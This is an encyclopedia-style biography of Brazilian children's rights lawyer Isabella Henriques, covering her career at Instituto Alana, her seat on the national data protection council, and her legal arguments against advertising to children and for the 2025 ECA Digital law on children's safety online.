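# Isabella Henriques: Brazilian children's rights lawyer and head of Instituto Alana

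## Legal training, career at Alana and public posts

Isabella Vieira Machado Henriques is a Brazilian children's rights lawyer who heads Instituto Alana, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for those rights. She joined Alana in 2006, after ten years as a litigator, and became its executive director in 2018. She has written books on advertising aimed at children (2006) and on children's fundamental rights in the digital environment (2023). In June 2024 Brazil's president appointed her to the National Council for Data Protection and Privacy (CNPD), which advises the country's data protection regulator, the ANPD.

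### The laws she works with

Article 227 of Brazil's 1988 Constitution gives the family, society and the state a shared duty to secure the rights of children and adolescents with "absolute priority". The Statute of the Child and Adolescent (Law 8.069, of 13 July 1990) sets out those rights in detail and defines children as people under twelve and adolescents as those from twelve to seventeen. The Consumer Defence Code (Law 8.078, of 11 September 1990) governs dealings between businesses and their customers. Its Article 37 prohibits abusive advertising, including advertisements that exploit a child's limited judgment and experience.

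The general data protection law, the LGPD (Law 13.709, of 14 August 2018), regulates what companies and public bodies may do with personal data. Its Article 14 requires anyone who processes the data of a child or adolescent to do so in that young person's best interest. In September 2025 Brazil added Law 15.211, which protects children and adolescents in digital environments and is usually called ECA Digital, after the Portuguese initials of the 1990 Statute. The Presidência da República cites Article 227, the 1990 Statute and Article 37 of the Consumer Defence Code in its decree implementing ECA Digital. The old rule on advertising is therefore now part of the legal basis for regulating digital services, and Henriques's career has also moved from advertising towards digital services.

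### University and law firms

Henriques earned a law degree in 1997, a master's in 2005 and a doctorate in 2022, all at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo. The master's and doctorate are in diffuse and collective rights, the Brazilian term for interests that a group holds in common, such as viewers' shared interest in an advertisement being lawful. Sérgio Seiji Shimura supervised her master's dissertation on abusive advertising and children's limited judgment, which she defended on 3 November 2005 before Patricia Miranda Pizzol and Vidal Serrano Nunes Júnior.

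Seventeen years later, on 31 October 2022, Henriques defended her doctoral thesis on the duty to guarantee children's absolute priority in the digital environment. Marcelo Gomes Sodré supervised it, and the examiners were Caitlin Mulholland, Flavia Piovesan, Georges Abboud and Danilo Doneda. Sodré is an authority on how Brazil built its national system of consumer protection. *Política Nacional de Proteção de Dados* (2026), a proposal for a national data protection policy by the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil, uses his book on that system as its guide to how national policies work. Doneda did much to move Brazilian law from a narrow idea of privacy, as a right to be left alone, towards people's control over information about themselves. Henriques already knew him, having assisted him and Willis Santiago Guerra Filho in teaching a professional master's course at the Escola de Direito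 do Brasil in 2019.

She began to practise before she graduated. From 1996 to 2001 she worked on civil, consumer and freedom-of-expression cases at Rodrigues Barbosa, Mac Dowell de Figueiredo & Gasparian, under the partners Taís Gasparian and Samuel Mac Dowell de Figueiredo. Until 2003 she then led a civil and consumer litigation team at Goulart Penteado, Iervolino & Lefosse, which worked in cooperation with the international firm Linklaters. Her last firm was Barbosa Müssnich & Aragão, where she led a team on civil and corporate disputes until 2006. Consumer law and free speech, which she worked on at her first firm, conflict when a state tries to restrict advertising to children.

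### Alana

Ana Lucia Villela, who trained in education and holds a master's degree in the psychology of education, founded Alana in the mid-1990s. It began as an institute and is now a group made up of Instituto Alana, Alana Lab, and the Alana Foundation, a philanthropic body in the United States. According to *Ana Lucia Villela*, a profile by the technology prize organiser XPRIZE, the foundation sponsors the XPRIZE Rainforest contest, and Villela co-founded a centre for research on Down syndrome at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She and Marcos Bessa Nisti are co-presidents of Alana, and Henriques reports to both.

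How Alana pays for its work is less clear. According to XPRIZE, Villela, a founder of Alana, sits on the boards of Itaú Bank and the holding company Itaúsa, but the XPRIZE profile does not cover Alana's budget. Her board seats are not evidence that the bank finances Alana, and they do not show how much of the money is her own.

Henriques joined Alana in 2006, within about a year of defending her dissertation, as general coordinator of Criança e Consumo ("Child and Consumption"), its new programme against the commercial exploitation of children. The job matched the subject of her dissertation almost exactly, and she held it for ten years. She became Alana's director of advocacy in 2016 and executive director of the institute in 2018. Since 2021 she has been executive director of the whole group.

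Alana's attention to personal data grew over the same period. In its 2023 dossier *Criança primeiro. Esse é o nosso porquê* ("Children first. That is our why"), Alana says it played a fundamental part in getting Article 14 into the LGPD while the bill was before Congress in 2018, having argued that the data of children and adolescents needed separate criteria. Alana wrote the dossier to support Henriques's candidacy for the CNPD, so it had every reason to emphasise its influence. The dossier does not describe what Henriques personally did on the bill.

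The later entries are easier to trace because they refer to documents that Alana filed. Alana answered an ANPD consultation in 2021 on how the LGPD should apply to small organisations, and another in 2022 on the legal grounds for processing children's data. It also used Brazil's freedom of information law to ask the state of São Paulo about the educational platforms in its schools. Human Rights Watch had reported that, during the pandemic, education technology companies improperly collected data on the state's pupils that could be used to target advertising at them.

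### Advisory posts

Since 2013 Henriques has belonged to the expert network for TIC Kids Online Brasil, a survey of how Brazilian children and adolescents use the internet. Cetic.br, a research centre of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, conducts the survey. The experts discuss which indicators it should measure and help analyse the data and assess the results. Instituto Alana says it contributes by improving the methods for gathering evidence on both the risks and the opportunities children meet online. This technical role gives a campaigning organisation some say in statistics that campaigners, companies and officials all use.

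In 2018 Henriques joined the council that advises the ombudsman of São Paulo's state public defender, which provides free legal help to people who cannot afford a lawyer. The ombudsman's office takes complaints and suggestions from the public about that service. In 2022 she became president of the São Paulo bar association's special commission on the rights of children and adolescents, which studies that field and takes positions on it. She held both posts, and her place in the survey network, when she stood for the CNPD in 2023. She has also belonged since 2018 to the academy of Hundred, an organisation concerned with innovation in education, and since 2023 to the deliberative council of Instituto Floresta Viva, though these roles are less central to her legal work.

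After Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won the presidential election in October 2022, Henriques worked briefly on his transition team. She sat in its human rights group and, as rapporteur of the subgroup on children and adolescents, was responsible for drawing up the subgroup's report. Alana belonged to the executive secretariat of Agenda 227, a coalition named after Article 227 of the constitution. During the campaign, the coalition had pressed the candidates to adopt a national plan for childhood and adolescence, which included a section on children's privacy that called for a regulatory agenda worked out with the ANPD. By 2023 the coalition had 398 signatory organisations.

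### The seat on the data protection council

The LGPD created the CNPD as a consultative body. It proposes guidelines for a national data protection policy, suggests actions to the ANPD, produces studies, holds public debates and spreads knowledge of the subject, but it cannot issue rules or fine anyone. Society nominates members for 13 of its 23 seats, as ANPD's *Voto 18* (2023) sets out, and three of those seats go to civil-society organisations that work on data protection. The other ten belong to ministries, the two houses of Congress, the councils that oversee judges and prosecutors, and the Internet Steering Committee.

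When Henriques applied to join the CNPD, its first membership had stopped functioning. After the change of government, nobody had appointed the council's new president or the other government members, and under the internal rules only the president could call a meeting. Data Privacy Brasil's *Prestação de Contas Mandato 2021-2023* (2023), an account of one councillor's term, partly attributes the stoppage to that concentration of power. The ANPD received 72 applications for the society seats and sent the government 13 lists of three names on 28 July 2023. Lula made the appointments on 25 June 2024. CNPD's *Relatório de Atividades 2024-2025* (2025) lists Henriques as a civil-society member for Instituto Alana and gives the term for such members as two years.

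Members of the new council suggested twelve themes for working groups in 2024, including children's data, but chose five others. That November, the council included children's data in its six priorities for the ANPD's regulatory agenda, particularly mentioning child influencers and "sharenting", or parents posting about their children online. The CNPD report attributes these priorities to the council as a whole, not to any individual member.

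CNPD's *Ata da 1ª Reunião Extraordinária do Conselho Consultivo* (2025), the minutes of an extraordinary meeting on 24 September 2025, records that Henriques proposed a working group on the data of children and adolescents. She told the council that about 86% of them had a profile on a social network. The proposal passed with 17 votes, compared with 19 for a group on data protection and artificial intelligence and 13 for one on credit and fraud. Henriques had suggested the group before Congress passed ECA Digital. Because the new law gave the ANPD a much larger role in protecting children online, the council's president, Lílian Cintra de Melo, proposed a separate group on implementing it. Henriques became coordinator of the children's data group and a member of the ECA Digital group. She also joined a group on data protection at work.

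At the next meeting, on 28 November 2025, Henriques disagreed with Rony Vainzof, who represents São Paulo's industrial federations, over how quickly to implement ECA Digital. Vainzof warned that companies were deeply worried about the compliance deadline, and objected that the ANPD had just opened a consultation on the law's main concepts with only fifteen days to reply. He feared that such haste could defeat the law's aims. Henriques answered that the law needed a collective effort from the regulator, the justice system and society, but that children and adolescents could not wait. She pointed to the case of Felca, a content creator whose video on the sexualisation of minors online had caused a national outcry that August. According to CNPD's *Ata da 6ª Reunião Ordinária do Conselho Consultivo* (2025), Cintra de Melo accepted that Vainzof's concern was pertinent but agreed with Henriques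 on the priority of children, and the timetable did not change.

Earlier in the same meeting, Henriques had herself asked for more time when the council was deciding whether to forward its members' separate comments on a draft guide to data sharing by public bodies. She disagreed with some of the comments and wanted to hear from the ANPD first. The president forwarded them anyway, on the understanding that they were individual comments and did not bind the council.

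The working group on children's data finished its report, CNPD's *Relatório Consolidado Grupo de Trabalho nº 2*, in 2026. The report surveys Brazilian law, organizes evidence from civil society, academics, industry, the justice system and the ANPD, examines how Italy's data protection authority has enforced the rules for children, and makes recommendations to the ANPD. Three people from Alana assisted the group, but the report is not a statement of Henriques's views or Alana's. Three of the group's seven members held seats for business bodies, and two other councillors, Bruno Bioni and Gabrielle Sarlet, led the writing of the legal chapter. That chapter contains the report's strongest reading of Article 14, which treats the child's best interest as a condition for valid processing as well as a guide to interpreting the rest of the law.

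By then, a law of 25 February 2026 had confirmed the conversion of the ANPD, the body the group was advising, from an authority into a full regulatory agency, the National Data Protection Agency, which kept the same initials. The council's suggestions for the agency's 2027–2028 agenda, received on 30 June 2026, included rules on profiling, behavioural advertising and the commercial exploitation of children. In a technical note on the agenda, ANPD (2026) found that many of the council's concerns matched the topics it had selected, though often with a different scope. The agency's own departments had also put forward several proposals on children, so it is hard to trace any item on the agenda to the council, let alone to one councillor.

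Henriques's two-year term on the council ran to June 2026. That month, Data Privacy Brasil still described Alana as a member. CPDP's *Isabella Henriques*, an undated speaker profile for a privacy conference, lists her council seat and her postdoctoral research at the University of Cologne on children's rights and AI governance. It is unclear whether the president has since reappointed her.

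## Advertising to children as an abuse of their limited judgment

Henriques took the title of her 2005 dissertation, *A publicidade abusiva em face da deficiência de julgamento e experiência da criança*, almost word for word from the second paragraph of Article 37 of the Consumer Defence Code, which classes advertising that exploits a child's "deficiency of judgment and experience" as abusive. The same paragraph also covers advertising that discriminates or incites violence. The Code treats abusive and misleading advertising as separate wrongs, so an accurate advertisement can still be abusive. Juruá published her book on the same subject, *Publicidade Abusiva Dirigida à Criança* ("Abusive Advertising Directed at Children"), in 2006.

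### The argument

Five years after defending the dissertation, Henriques (2010) argued in *Controle social e regulação da publicidade infantil* that Brazilian law already prohibited all advertising aimed at children under twelve. She began with child psychology, writing that until about the age of eight, children cannot tell an advertisement from the programme around it. Between eight and twelve, she wrote, they can, but they do not yet understand that its purpose is to persuade them. She took these thresholds from Erling Bjurström's research review for the Swedish Consumer Agency and also cited a 2004 report by the American Psychological Association.

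Each age group then falls under a different article of the Code. Article 36 requires advertisers to present their messages so that consumers easily and immediately identify them as advertising, which is impossible if the viewer is too young to know what advertising is. Article 37 covers older children, who recognise a commercial but cannot examine it critically, so an advertiser who addresses them profits from their limited judgment. For this step Henriques cited Vidal Serrano Nunes Júnior, an examiner of her dissertation. She also read the Code together with the Constitution, the 1990 Statute and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which give priority to the child's interests in any conflict. On this reading, the prohibition covers every product and needs no new statute.

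Henriques's argument is weakest where it moves from some advertisements to all of them. Article 37 condemns advertising that takes advantage of a child's limited judgment, and a judge could read that as requiring a separate decision about each advertisement. Henriques holds that any advertisement addressed to a child takes such advantage by its nature. For a six-year-old, Article 36 alone gives her a strong case. The case is weaker for an eleven-year-old, and *Publicidade de alimentos dirigida às crianças*, her own slides for a Senate hearing, places the beginnings of independent critical judgment between ten and twelve (Henriques, 2009). A limit at twelve matches the Statute's definition of a child and is easy to apply, but children's judgment develops gradually.

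The São Paulo judge Juliana Morais Bicudo (2019), in *A publicidade dirigida à criança*, used Jean Piaget's theory of child development to explain how the exploitation works. Children between two and seven tend to believe and obey the people they look up to, so a television presenter who recommends a snack has some of a parent's authority. Children transfer their affection for a licensed cartoon character to the product, and child actors appeal to their urge to imitate. For children over seven, advertisers prefer to show groups playing together, because cooperation matters more at that age. Bicudo's account makes the mechanism plausible, but she was applying a general theory to advertising and did not measure how strongly any of these techniques affects a child.

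Henriques's 2010 article was mainly about food. More than half of the advertising aimed at Brazilian children was for food, she wrote, and about 80% of that was for products high in salt, fat or sugar or for drinks of little nutritional value. She relied on an estimate by J. L. Veerman and colleagues that a complete ban on television food advertising to American children aged six to twelve would reduce the number who were obese by 14% to 33%, while partial limits would achieve little. Henriques acknowledged that obesity has many causes. Her legal argument does not depend on these figures, since Article 37 concerns a child's judgment, whether or not the product is harmful.

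### Complaints and campaigns

Under Henriques, Criança e Consumo's legal team received complaints from the public and wrote to advertisers, agencies and broadcasters. It could not fine companies or take advertisements off the air, so it took cases to bodies that could: public prosecutors, the consumer protection agencies known as Procons, the Ministry of Justice and the health regulator, Anvisa. A second team worked on education and research, and a third on publicity.

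Henriques described several early cases in her article. The food company Sadia had promoted a set of five mascots dressed for the sports of the Pan American Games. A child needed five packages and a sum of money to get each mascot, so a full set required 25 packages within the promotion's 40 days. São Paulo's Procon fined the company. Another complaint concerned Burger King and the Brazilian chain Bob's, which would not sell children the advertised toy without the meal. Brazilian law forbids such tied sales, in which customers must buy one thing to get another. Federal prosecutors went further than the complaint and argued that any toy used to attract under-twelves was unlawful, even if it was sold separately. When the companies refused to settle, the prosecutors sued both chains and McDonald's, which did sell its toys separately. The case was still before the federal courts in 2010. São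 Paulo's state prosecutors brought two more suits after complaints about collectible toys that PepsiCo offered with Cheetos and Nestlé with sugary cereals. Both suits covered the packaging as well as the television commercials.

Criança e Consumo (2016) used the same reasoning against Sestini, a maker of school bags, over its back-to-school marketing of backpacks, pencil cases and lunch boxes. Because these products do not cause obesity, the programme had to rely on the child's limited judgment alone.

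The programme also campaigned for new rules. Henriques believed the advertising was already illegal, but she wanted a specific law to end the argument over interpretation, because she considered Brazilian judges conservative on the subject and several public bodies each regulated part of the media, with none responsible for the whole. Bill 5,921 of 2001, which she called the most emblematic of that debate, was still before Congress when she wrote. On food advertising, she considered the most relevant bill to be a 2009 Senate proposal that would have restricted radio and television advertising of unhealthy food to between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m. and banned directing it at children or adolescents.

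It had less success at Anvisa, where it took part in a consultation that opened in 2006. The regulator's first draft would have limited how unhealthy food could be advertised to children. The food industry replied that Anvisa had no authority over commercial advertising. The final rule of 2010 required health warnings but left out the restrictions on advertising to children.

### Resolution 163

In 2014 the campaign got its broad rule from a different body. Conanda, the national council for the rights of children and adolescents, approved Resolution 163 on 13 March, and the government published it on 4 April. Conanda's *Resolução nº 163, de 13 de março de 2014* (2014) applies to all "marketing communication", a term that takes in commercials, websites, packaging, promotions, live shows and the arrangement of goods in shops. Directing any of this at a child is abusive if the aim is to persuade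 the child to consume something and the advertiser uses features such as:

- childish language, special effects or excessive colour
- children's songs, or music sung by children's voices
- images of children
- people or celebrities who appeal to children
- children's characters or presenters
- cartoons or animation
- dolls and similar figures
- promotions with prizes, collectible gifts or other offers that appeal to children
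- competitions or games that appeal to children

The list is open-ended, and the rule applies at any hour of the day and to products for adults as well as for children. In nurseries and schools up to the end of elementary education, all advertising is abusive whatever its style, including advertising on uniforms and teaching materials. Public-interest campaigns on subjects such as health or safety are exempt unless they are an advertising strategy. Adolescents get weaker protection through general principles, such as the principle that an advertiser must not make them feel inferior for lacking a product. The Resolution's four articles contain no penalties.

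Henriques had already listed the criteria in a note to her 2010 article, taking them from a version of bill 5,921 that the consumer affairs committee of the Chamber of Deputies had approved. Conanda adopted them almost word for word, although the bill had not become law.

Readers disagreed from the start about whether the Resolution banned advertising to children. Alana's Criança e Consumo told the public in its leaflet *Publicidade Infantil é ilegal* (2014) that such advertising was now prohibited. The Library of Congress's *Brazil* (2014) also reported a ban, in force from the day of publication. Georgetown University's *Resolution on Advertising and Marketing Communication to Children and Adolescents*, however, describes the Resolution as non-binding guidance for other policies.

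### The Bauducco judgment

The argument reached a high court through a case that began well before the Resolution. Pandurata Alimentos, which owns the Bauducco brand, ran a promotion called "É Hora de Shrek" ("It's Shrek Time"). It offered a watch featuring the animated film character Shrek to customers who bought five products from its "Gulosos" snack line. Criança e Consumo traces the case to a complaint it made in 2007. São Paulo's state prosecutors then brought a public civil action, a lawsuit on behalf of consumers as a group, and the state court ruled against the company.

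Pandurata appealed to the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court on the interpretation of federal statutes. The court's *Recurso Especial Nº 1.558.086* lists the prosecutors as the opposing party and Alana as *amicus curiae*, an outside organisation that the court allows to submit arguments. Alana started the matter and helped argue the appeal, but the prosecutors brought the lawsuit.

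On 10 March 2016 the court's Second Panel ruled against Pandurata, following the opinion of Justice Humberto Martins. The official summary called the promotion "doubly abusive" because it aimed food advertising at children, contrary to Article 37, and tied the watch to the purchase of five products, contrary to Article 39. The panel added that a tied sale would be unlawful even between adults.

No consumer had complained, but Justice Herman Benjamin (2016) said in *Manifestação do Ministro Herman Benjamin* that the Code requires neither a complaint nor a proven result, because the practice itself is the violation. He also said it did not matter whether the snacks endangered anyone's health or safety, since the Code above all protects a person's freedom to decide. He asked where that freedom is in a child who is drawn to a Shrek watch. His reasoning is close to Henriques's own argument and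 is not limited to food.

The judgment is narrower. *30 anos, 30 histórias*, the Superior Tribunal de Justiça's book about its cases, presents it as the first precedent to treat *food* advertising aimed at children as abusive. The tied sale gave the panel a second and easier ground for ruling against the company. Because one panel decided the case in an ordinary appeal, the ruling carries weight with lower courts but does not bind them. In 2017 the court extended the precedent to the Sadia mascots, allowing an appeal by São Paulo's Procon. It reasoned that the decision to buy food belongs to parents, especially when childhood obesity is a serious public health problem. That reasoning would not easily apply to Sestini's backpacks. Both cases also involved collecting packages to get a gift, so neither settled whether a plain television commercial for a doll is lawful. Both promotions came years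 before Resolution 163, and the court did not need to rule on its validity.

### The industry's objections

Advertisers and broadcasters have long argued that restrictions amount to censorship of "commercial freedom of expression". As Henriques summarises their case, democracy needs a free press, a free press needs money that does not come from the state, and advertising supplies it. Censorship is a serious charge in Brazil, which lived under a military dictatorship for two decades. Henriques replies that advertising is a commercial activity and does not deserve the protection that the law gives to ideas. Even if it did, she argues, no right is absolute, and this one would have to yield to children's rights. Her reply does not resolve the question of funding. In her 2016 preface to *Criança e consumo*, a book by Olmos, Souza and colleagues for the programme's tenth anniversary, she wrote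 that the funding of children's audiovisual productions still needed serious discussion.

A second objection is that parents control the money and should say no themselves. Henriques points out that advertisers go to the child because the child can influence the parents. She cites a survey in which 85% of São Paulo parents agreed that advertising affected what their children asked for. Article 227 also divides responsibility for children between family, society and the state, so companies cannot leave all of it to the family. In the Sadia case, the court used the same premise against the advertisers, reasoning that if parents decide what food to buy, companies should address the parents.

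The industry also says that state intervention is unnecessary because advertisers already police themselves through Conar, the advertising self-regulation council, whose code has an article on children. Henriques objected in 2010 that the advertising market created, runs and pays for Conar, and that the council therefore serves the sector it is supposed to control. She added that it does not reach the whole country or every advertiser. By 2016 she was more open to self-regulation as a complement to the law, and in her preface she put "effective self-regulation" on the programme's future agenda. Her interests widened similarly in the books she edited with Veet Vivarta, who had earlier edited a collection on childhood and consumption for Alana. *Publicidade de Alimentos e Crianças* (2013) covers the regulation of food advertising in Brazil and abroad, and *Autorregulação da Publicidade Infantil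 no Brasil e no Mundo* (2017) compares self-regulation of advertising to children in Brazil and elsewhere.

According to Mondaq (2017), the industry holds that only an ordinary statute can impose the limits in Resolution 163, and has always seen the Resolution as an "ineffective backdoor prohibition". Criança e Consumo responded by commissioning a legal opinion, *A Constitucionalidade da Resolução 163 do Conselho Nacional dos Direitos da Criança*, from Bruno Miragem (2014), a law professor who then headed the consumer law institute Brasilcon. The industry's case is stronger because Conanda took its criteria from a bill that Congress had not yet passed. But Henriques had argued since 2005 that the Code already prohibits all advertising to children. If she is right, Conanda only explained how to recognise advertising that was already illegal. The Resolution is harder to defend if Article 37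 requires a judgment on each advertisement.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Article 37 remains the general rule. Mondaq noted in 2017 that the law did not ban advertising to children outright, but that courts had become more willing to find particular campaigns abusive, and companies still face that uncertainty. Enforcement against advertising on television, on packaging, in shops and in schools still depends on a Procon or a prosecutor taking up a case, and on a judge agreeing. This can be slow. Nearly nine years passed between Alana's complaint about the Shrek watches and the final judgment.

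The situation has changed more online. In her 2016 preface, Henriques warned that children were receiving endless advertising on the internet without any supervision. ECA Digital, the 2025 law on protecting minors online, prohibits companies from profiling children and adolescents to target them with commercial advertising, and puts the ANPD in charge of enforcement. Digital advertising therefore now has a public body with clear responsibility for the problem, which Henriques found lacking in 2010. The law gives the agency power only over digital services, however, so consumer authorities still handle cases such as toys in cereal boxes.

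## Absolute priority and the design of digital platforms

Alana first took formal action on an online service in February 2007, when Henriques was coordinating Criança e Consumo. São Paulo's state prosecutors were investigating Habbo Hotel, a virtual world built by the Finnish company Sulake, and asked Alana for technical advice. Players had their own rooms, chatted, played games and bought items with "Habbo coins", which cost real money. Sulake aimed the site at teenagers over 13, but it was very popular with much younger children. According to *Crianças e adolescentes primeiro*, Instituto Alana's book about the making of ECA Digital, Alana reported that the site could cause compulsive use, did not check ages, kept personal data insecurely, and exposed children to unsuitable or violent content.

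In a filing attached to its reply, Instituto Alana (2007) asked the prosecutors to investigate similar sites too, including Level Up Games. That June, it sent evidence in *Juntada de documentos* (Instituto Alana, 2007) about a game called *The Duel*, whose online shop sold weapons and an access pass that let players above level five keep playing. The sales pitch was part of the game, unlike a toy in a cereal box, which persuades a child to ask for the cereal. Of the four faults at Habbo, only the unsuitable content could be fixed by deleting something, because the other three came from how Sulake had built the service.

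In 2012 Sulake silenced all chat on the site after evidence emerged of sexually explicit material there. It restored chat country by country, with Brazil among the first, according to The Next Web's *After child sex scandal, Habbo reopens in France, Germany and more*. The episode supports Alana's early worry about the site but does not show that the São Paulo inquiry changed anything.

### What absolute priority requires

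Fifteen years after the Habbo inquiry, Henriques completed her doctoral thesis on absolute priority online, and in 2023 she published the book *Direitos Fundamentais da Criança no Ambiente Digital* ("Fundamental Rights of the Child in the Digital Environment"). She had already used Article 227 against advertisers who wanted to leave everything to parents. The same reasoning applies to platforms, because a company is part of society and so shares the duty to put children's rights first.

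In his doctoral thesis at the University of São Paulo, *Levando os direitos das crianças a sério*, Henriques's colleague at Alana, Pedro Hartung (2019), took up the harder question of how courts should apply "absolute priority". He thanked Henriques in the thesis for her teaching. Hartung used the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy's distinction between rules, which either apply or do not, and principles, which judges must weigh because they have to be realised as far as the facts and competing principles allow. Hartung argues that absolute priority is both a rule and a principle, and that as a principle it carries a high weight before anyone looks at the details of a case. It binds every branch of the state and also affects relations between private parties, such as a company and a child.

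The best interests principle differs from absolute priority. Under the UN Convention, the child's interests are "a primary consideration" in decisions affecting the child, so other considerations can outweigh them. Someone also has to work out what those interests are. Hartung proposes that judges first apply any existing rules and then weigh the child's own rights and interests against one another, leaving out everyone else's. He treats priority and best interests as parts of one fundamental right, but the distinction is fairly clear, since judging best interests means identifying what the child needs, while giving priority means ranking that need above what others want.

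A video feed might automatically start the next clip for a thirteen-year-old at eleven at night. In slides for the Chamber of Deputies, Renato Godoi of Alana explained that more screen time gives the company more data for targeting advertisements and more profit from showing them. A best-interests analysis would weigh the child's sleep, health and privacy against the same child's interest in play, friendship and information. The result might be that automatic play should stop at night while the service itself stays available. If best interests are only a primary consideration, a judge could still give some weight to the company's objection that the change would reduce its revenue. Under absolute priority, the child's rights come first, and the lost revenue would not justify keeping automatic play on at night.

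The example is easy because protecting the child conflicts only with financial interests. If protecting the child requires adults to prove their age to read lawful material, the child's rights conflict with the adults' rights. The word "absolute" obscures the choice between treating priority as a rule, under which the child's rights would always prevail, and treating it as a weighty principle, under which the adults' rights sometimes could.

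### Rights by design and the duty of care

A judge usually sees a feed only after children have been using it for years. Under children's rights by design, a company considers how each feature will affect children while it is still planning the product, and makes the protective setting the default so that families don't have to find it in a menu. Instituto Alana promoted the idea in a paper published with Unicef, the UN children's agency, arguing that the child's best interests should be considered throughout the digital environment. With the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro, it also translated the British data regulator's Age-Appropriate Design Code into Portuguese. The code gave Brazilian lawyers a working model of how to turn the general idea into standards for companies.

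Design standards still need a legal duty to support them. Criança e Consumo commissioned an opinion from Ana Frazão, a lawyer and professor at the University of Brasília, and Henriques wrote the introduction. In *Dever geral de cuidado das plataformas diante de crianças e adolescentes*, Frazão (2021) argued that platforms owe children a general duty of care, which obliges them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm they can foresee. Brazil's 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil, was narrower and generally made a platform liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. Such an order can remove one video but does little to stop a recommendation system from recommending similar ones.

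The duty of care also makes the case less dependent on the Constitution. A University of Sussex policy brief, *Dever de cuidado e plataformas de internet no Brasil*, looks for the duty's sources in civil, consumer, environmental and data protection law, in anti-corruption compliance, and in the rules protecting children and the elderly. A judge who doubts that Article 227 binds companies directly could reach a similar result from those sources. But "reasonable steps" is vague, and a company may learn what it should have done only after a court rules, whereas a statute can give clearer instructions.

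### Data protection and General Comment 25

Article 14 of the LGPD, for which Alana claims much of the credit, is one of two texts that came before the statute. It includes a small design rule: a company may not make a child's access to a game or app conditional on providing more personal data than the activity requires. The rule addresses one of the faults Alana had found at Habbo Hotel, but it does not cover features that encourage compulsive use.

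General Comment 25, issued by the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child in 2021, is broader and explains that every right in the Convention also applies online. A general comment interprets the Convention and carries no penalties, so its effect in Brazil depends on whether lawyers and officials use it. Instituto Alana says that it sent the Committee material on commercial exploitation during the drafting, organised the Latin American launch and translated the text. By its own account, it also wrote an annotated edition with São Paulo's state prosecutors, and in 2023 it was preparing four practical booklets on child performers on social media, violence, advertising and data protection. The publications are easy to verify, but it is hard to tell whether Alana influenced the Committee's wording.

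### How bill 2628 became law

Senator Alessandro Vieira introduced bill 2628 in 2022. He had already tried to regulate platforms with a 2020 bill on disinformation, which passed the Senate in under two months and then stalled in the Chamber. The new bill was about children, a cause that politicians with little else in common could agree on.

In the Senate, the human rights committee approved the bill without amendments, as Senator Flávio Arns had recommended, and the constitution committee examined it next. Arns then reported on it again for the committee on communication and digital law. Arns (2024) listed the "absolute prevalence" of children's interests and their protection from undue commercial exploitation among the bill's foundations. Henriques had worked with similar ideas since her dissertation, but they are also standard in Brazilian children's law, so the wording does not prove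 that she or Alana supplied it. Senado Federal lists representatives of the advertisers' and game developers' associations among the speakers at the first public hearing.

While Congress debated, Alana kept filing complaints about individual cases. In June 2024 it reported Meta to São Paulo's prosecutors over child influencers advertising gambling on Instagram, and an updated complaint that October named nine of them. Instituto Alana reports that in the 2025 TIC Kids Online survey, 37% of children aged eleven and twelve and 63% of those aged fifteen to seventeen had come across gambling promotions.

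The Senate passed the bill in 2024 and sent it to the Chamber, where the deputy Jadyel Alencar became its rapporteur in the communication committee. In slides included in the June 2025 minutes of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br, 2025), Godoi praised the ban on using behavioural profiles and emotional analysis to target commercial advertising, citing General Comment 25 and the European Union's Digital Services Act in support. Marina Fernandes of the consumer group Idec, an ally, stressed the duty of care, best interests by design and the same ban.

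On 6 August 2025, Felca published the video that Henriques later cited to the data protection council. He had opened a new Instagram account and found that the recommendation system soon offered him sexualised content involving children and adolescents. The video had over 34 million views within four days. Six weeks later, on 17 September, the bill became Law 15.211. Many people call it the Felca Law, including the state prosecutors of Minas Gerais (MPMG) in *A proteção infantojuvenil no ambiente digital*, an issue of their legal journal.

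Felca's video explains the bill's quick passage better than its content, since the Senate had approved the bill the year before and organisations including Alana and Idec had spent years on the ideas in it. Within Alana, Godoi presented the case to deputies, Hartung directed policy and children's rights, and Maria Mello coordinated the digital programme. Henriques led the organisation, wrote her thesis on the underlying duty, introduced the Frazão opinion and signed the preface to Alana's book with Mello and the founder, Ana Lucia Villela. She therefore helped prepare the legal argument, but her role in negotiating the bill's text is harder to establish.

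### What the law requires

ECA Digital took effect on 17 March 2026. It applies to digital products and services that minors can access, including social networks, games, app stores and operating systems. Besides the ban on profiling for advertising, its main requirements are these, according to ANPD's *Perguntas e respostas sobre o ECA Digital* (2026), an official guide written with the justice ministry and the president's communications office:

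- Services must build in safety from the start and choose settings that discourage compulsive use.
- Social media accounts of users under sixteen must be linked to an account of a parent or guardian.
- Parents must have simple tools to limit time, restrict contacts and control recommendations.
- Sites offering pornography, gambling or other prohibited material can no longer rely on users to declare their own age.
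- Games must switch off loot boxes, paid boxes with random contents, for players who have not proved they are adults.
- Services with more than a million users under eighteen must publish a transparency report every six months.

Services must also report and immediately remove content that appears to involve sexual abuse, abduction or grooming, without waiting for a court order. A new national centre run by the Federal Police receives the reports. Before paying for or promoting content that regularly uses a child's image or daily life, a platform must ask the parents to provide a judge's authorisation.

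The rules on compulsive use are the most relevant to the feed in the earlier example. Companies may not obstruct a user who wants to leave, send notifications that create false urgency, or offer unpredictable rewards that encourage compulsive behaviour. The official guide's examples do not include infinite scrolling or automatic play, although Instituto Alana's *A internet não foi pensada para crianças e adolescentes. Até agora* lists those two first among habit-forming features. The ANPD has to regulate the details, so how far the law changes the ordinary feed depends heavily on the agency.

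Public bodies began with preparatory steps that penalised no company. The day after the law's enactment, federal prosecutors in São Paulo used MPF's *Portaria nº 493, de 18 de setembro de 2025* (2025) to open a procedure to monitor compliance. By early April 2026 the ANPD had issued preliminary guidance on reliable age checks, which Goulart and Serafim (2026) listed in the podcast episode *ECA Digital com Paulo Rená*. According to the official guide, full implementation would take time because products in several sectors had to change.

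### Parents, inequality and age bans

Henriques discussed the new rules in 2026 on *Deu Tilt*, a podcast from the Brazilian media company UOL. She divided online risks into four kinds: content, contact, conduct and contract. Researchers use these terms for what children see, who approaches them, how they and other young people behave, and the terms on which companies take their data or money. Habbo Hotel posed at least three of these risks in 2007, through its violent content, chat rooms full of strangers and paid coins.

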